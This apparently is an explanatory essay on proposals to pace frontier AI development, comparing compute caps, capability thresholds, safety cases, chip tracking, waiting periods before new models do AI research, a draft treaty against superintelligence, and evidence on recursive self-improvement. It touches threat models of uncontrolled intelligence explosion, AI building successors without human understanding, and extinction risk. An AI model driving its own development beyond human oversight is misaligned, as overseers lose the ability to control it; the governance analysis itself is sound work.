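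To enforce this, companies would log every job their chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The sorting is difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, which would make it harder for companies to excuse such work as safety research but would also discourage some safety work. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

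### Why Amodei prefers capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, so better algorithms do not loosen it and only bring models to it sooner.

In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing used for capability research or blocking models that crossed thresholds without matching safeguards. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by November Amodei preferred thresholds, administered by a qualified agency, because they reward companies for making models safer instead of only slowing their work. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, but only one can show that its model is under control. A cap on computing would treat them alike, whereas a threshold would let the careful company continue and give the other a reason to invest in safety.

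Parekh, who writes for investors, adds that a cap, unlike a threshold, would directly reduce demand for chips. Thresholds are therefore easier for the industry to accept, but they can still be strict. He considers Amodei's version close to a licence to train, since the government could stop a model before anyone outside the company had used it.

The weak point of safety-case-based pacing is the evidence a company would have to provide. Westover, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. In his view, auditors would have to rely on contested judgements under pressure from the company, and might approve dangerous models. He also thinks that thresholds may trigger a slowdown too late.

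A cap is crude, but it requires only counting, so it still works if the tests miss a danger. A threshold is better targeted but only as reliable as the tests. A government that doubted its tests could sensibly use both, with a cap to provide time and thresholds for deciding who may proceed. Leicht also wants to combine different kinds of limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a written safety argument because it is a number. But they think a developer could still make a capable model score badly, and they prefer other limits.

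### Finding the chips

Each of these limits depends on knowing where the computers are. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could register new chips at the factory and record every sale. Registration shows who owns a chip but not what it is used for. Electricity use suggests whether a data centre is busy, and inspectors can check whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. None of these methods can detect progress that comes from better research ideas.

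Older chips are harder to find because manufacturers sold them before anyone kept a register. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's November essay supports three bills on chip controls, including one on chip security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would help against smuggling, but it would not reveal how owners used the chips.

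Rules that don't mention computing power need this information too. Lifland, another researcher at the AI Futures Project, points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. An auditor who can account for all of a company's chips can also check whether it is keeping a promise to wait.

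### Waiting before a new model does research

Amodei's proposed speed limit would keep a significantly better model out of capability research for 60 to 90 days. He describes AI's role in research as a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building its own successors without people intervening or understanding the process. He thinks AI can't yet do the latter but might soon. A waiting period draws a line between the two that an auditor can check with only a date and a record of which model did the work.

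*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates, with wide uncertainty, of how much time the rule would gain if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
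| Anthropic's 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These delays are far shorter than the 360 to 540 days you would get from multiplying the wait by six generations, because researchers keep working with older models in the meantime. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would also postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Delaying one stage of training causes little overall delay if the rest of the company's research continues.

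If each generation of models must wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast AI works. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a 2026 post by the users elifland and romeo, favours combining a compute cap, which slows research immediately, with a wait, which matters more later. It also discusses a freeze, under which companies could never use models above a chosen level of ability for AI research.

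### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The strictest detailed plan would stop progress instead of pacing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join.

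Its main limits are:

- No training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones are free.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Researchers may not work on methods that lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

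Some models that were already public in 2025 took more computing to train than the top limit allows. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised ones, for example for self-driving cars.

The 16-chip rule fits the top limit of 10²⁴ operations, because 16 chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about two years to reach it. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, the rule would have to tighten to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Enforcing it would eventually mean inspecting ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they want to restrict research into better algorithms.

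To verify the treaty, governments would combine chip records, intelligence, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, though devices built into the hardware might later replace some visits. Officials would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general AI, so interviewing them is at least conceivable. Violators would first face sanctions. If those failed, member countries could take stronger action to disrupt the project.

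Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency measures. Because existing chips would remain, a country that openly left the treaty might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it.

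They would lift the limits only after researchers had spent years solving problems in controlling AI, which might take decades. They mainly argue that nobody would accept a 10% chance of extinction in any other industry. This is a strong reason to go much slower, but whether it justifies waiting decades depends on how quickly the risk would fall and whose interests count. In Bostrom's main calculation, even an 80% starting risk justified waiting no more than about 14 years, though counting future generations would allow a far longer wait.

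The limits may also already be out of date. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 can achieve as much as a run of 10²⁵ could when the draft appeared, and 10²⁵ is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. Scher and colleagues expected this and allow the council to change the thresholds.

### How much AI research AI now does

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. But code is only part of research. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

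OpenAI and Google give no comparable percentage, but both told researchers that AI assists with nearly all technical work. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

The crucial question for regulators is whether this help feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. In their model, this happens when

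a × b × c > 1

Here a is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, b is how much research effort increases when models become more capable, and c is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. The paper estimates a at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The product of a, b and c is therefore above 1 if b is more than about 0.15 (1/6.5). That means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

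One estimate of the actual gain is roughly 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four, while 15% would give more than nine. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness grew quickly, so the latest models may be closer to the 15% threshold.

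Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, look further ahead to a time when AI does all the research. They cite estimates that doubling research effort would then more than double algorithmic efficiency, enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. If nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

Several things could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments need computing power, and if they need more as models grow, software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Training time could also slow progress, since a single large run can take three months. Millions of AI researchers might also duplicate each other's work or struggle to combine their results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says models of an intelligence explosion have left out this limit. The evidence supports taking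 an explosion seriously, but doesn't show that one has begun or will.

### Why recursive self-improvement makes limits harder

A compute cap would be much less effective if acceleration became self-sustaining. Before that point, progress slows if the number of researchers and chips stays constant. After it, progress would keep speeding up anyway, so regulators would have to cut computing power or restrict what models may do. A cap therefore works best before the danger is obvious, which is also when it is hardest to persuade people to accept one.

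A small lead could also grow. Suppose one developer is three months ahead and reaches a model that makes its research ten times as fast. When its rival reaches an equally good model three months later, the leader has done work that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in this way even a small difference in skill could open large gaps in power between companies or countries. Theft, copying and published research would narrow the gap, while secrecy would widen it.

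The motive to accelerate would therefore be strongest when limits mattered most. A company might accept a three-month delay while its rivals are only three months behind, but would find the delay much harder to accept if those months could decide who dominates the industry. Governments have a similar problem. Chan and colleagues point out that a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to threaten or attack it first.

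Limits designed in advance could avoid some of this pressure, since no one yet knows who would benefit most from breaking them. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence appears. They would start by requiring companies to report how much research AI does and how people oversee it, because current reporting laws largely don't cover what happens inside a company before release. These reports would be useful even if an explosion never came, though companies would need to report more than the share of code that AI writes. A waiting period before companies could use their newest models in research would also slow the leader's gains. If every developer had to wait equally long, however, the leader could still start first.

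### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

Opponents of strict limits worry about the surveillance needed to enforce them. An audit of a company's chips mostly examines machines, but a ban on research requires officials to monitor people, including academics who have never trained a large model. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict some nuclear research and carry out extensive surveillance. Those precedents make their plan less unusual, but a government with the power to question AI researchers could still use it against critics. The objection is much weaker against a cap or waiting period that applies to a handful of large companies.

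A system that can halt AI worldwide also concentrates power, in this case mainly in Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, with little public oversight. If that is the likely alternative, a council of governments may be less dangerous. The argument is weaker if several companies are likely to stay close in capability, since they would restrain each other without a council. An intelligence explosion would make that balance of power less likely to last.

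The benefits lost by limiting AI development depend on what the limit restricts. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so preventing one could lead to many deaths even as it reduced the risk to everyone's lives. A rule could also provide computing for safety research without delaying those cures. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the economist who modelled the takeoff period asks whether extra computing for safety should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from customers means slower or fewer services today but doesn't delay new capabilities.

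Gan finds that moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. With the same limit on customers' losses, both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. Someone waiting for a cure might prefer this to a slowdown. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still enormous, and the result assumes that more computing reliably produces safety knowledge.

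Leicht makes a case for pacing that even people who want faster AI could accept. If AI advances faster than the government can respond, he expects politicians to turn to blunt measures such as closing a laboratory or banning new models. A moderate limit that officials had prepared in advance could harm the industry much less than a ban written in the week after a disaster.
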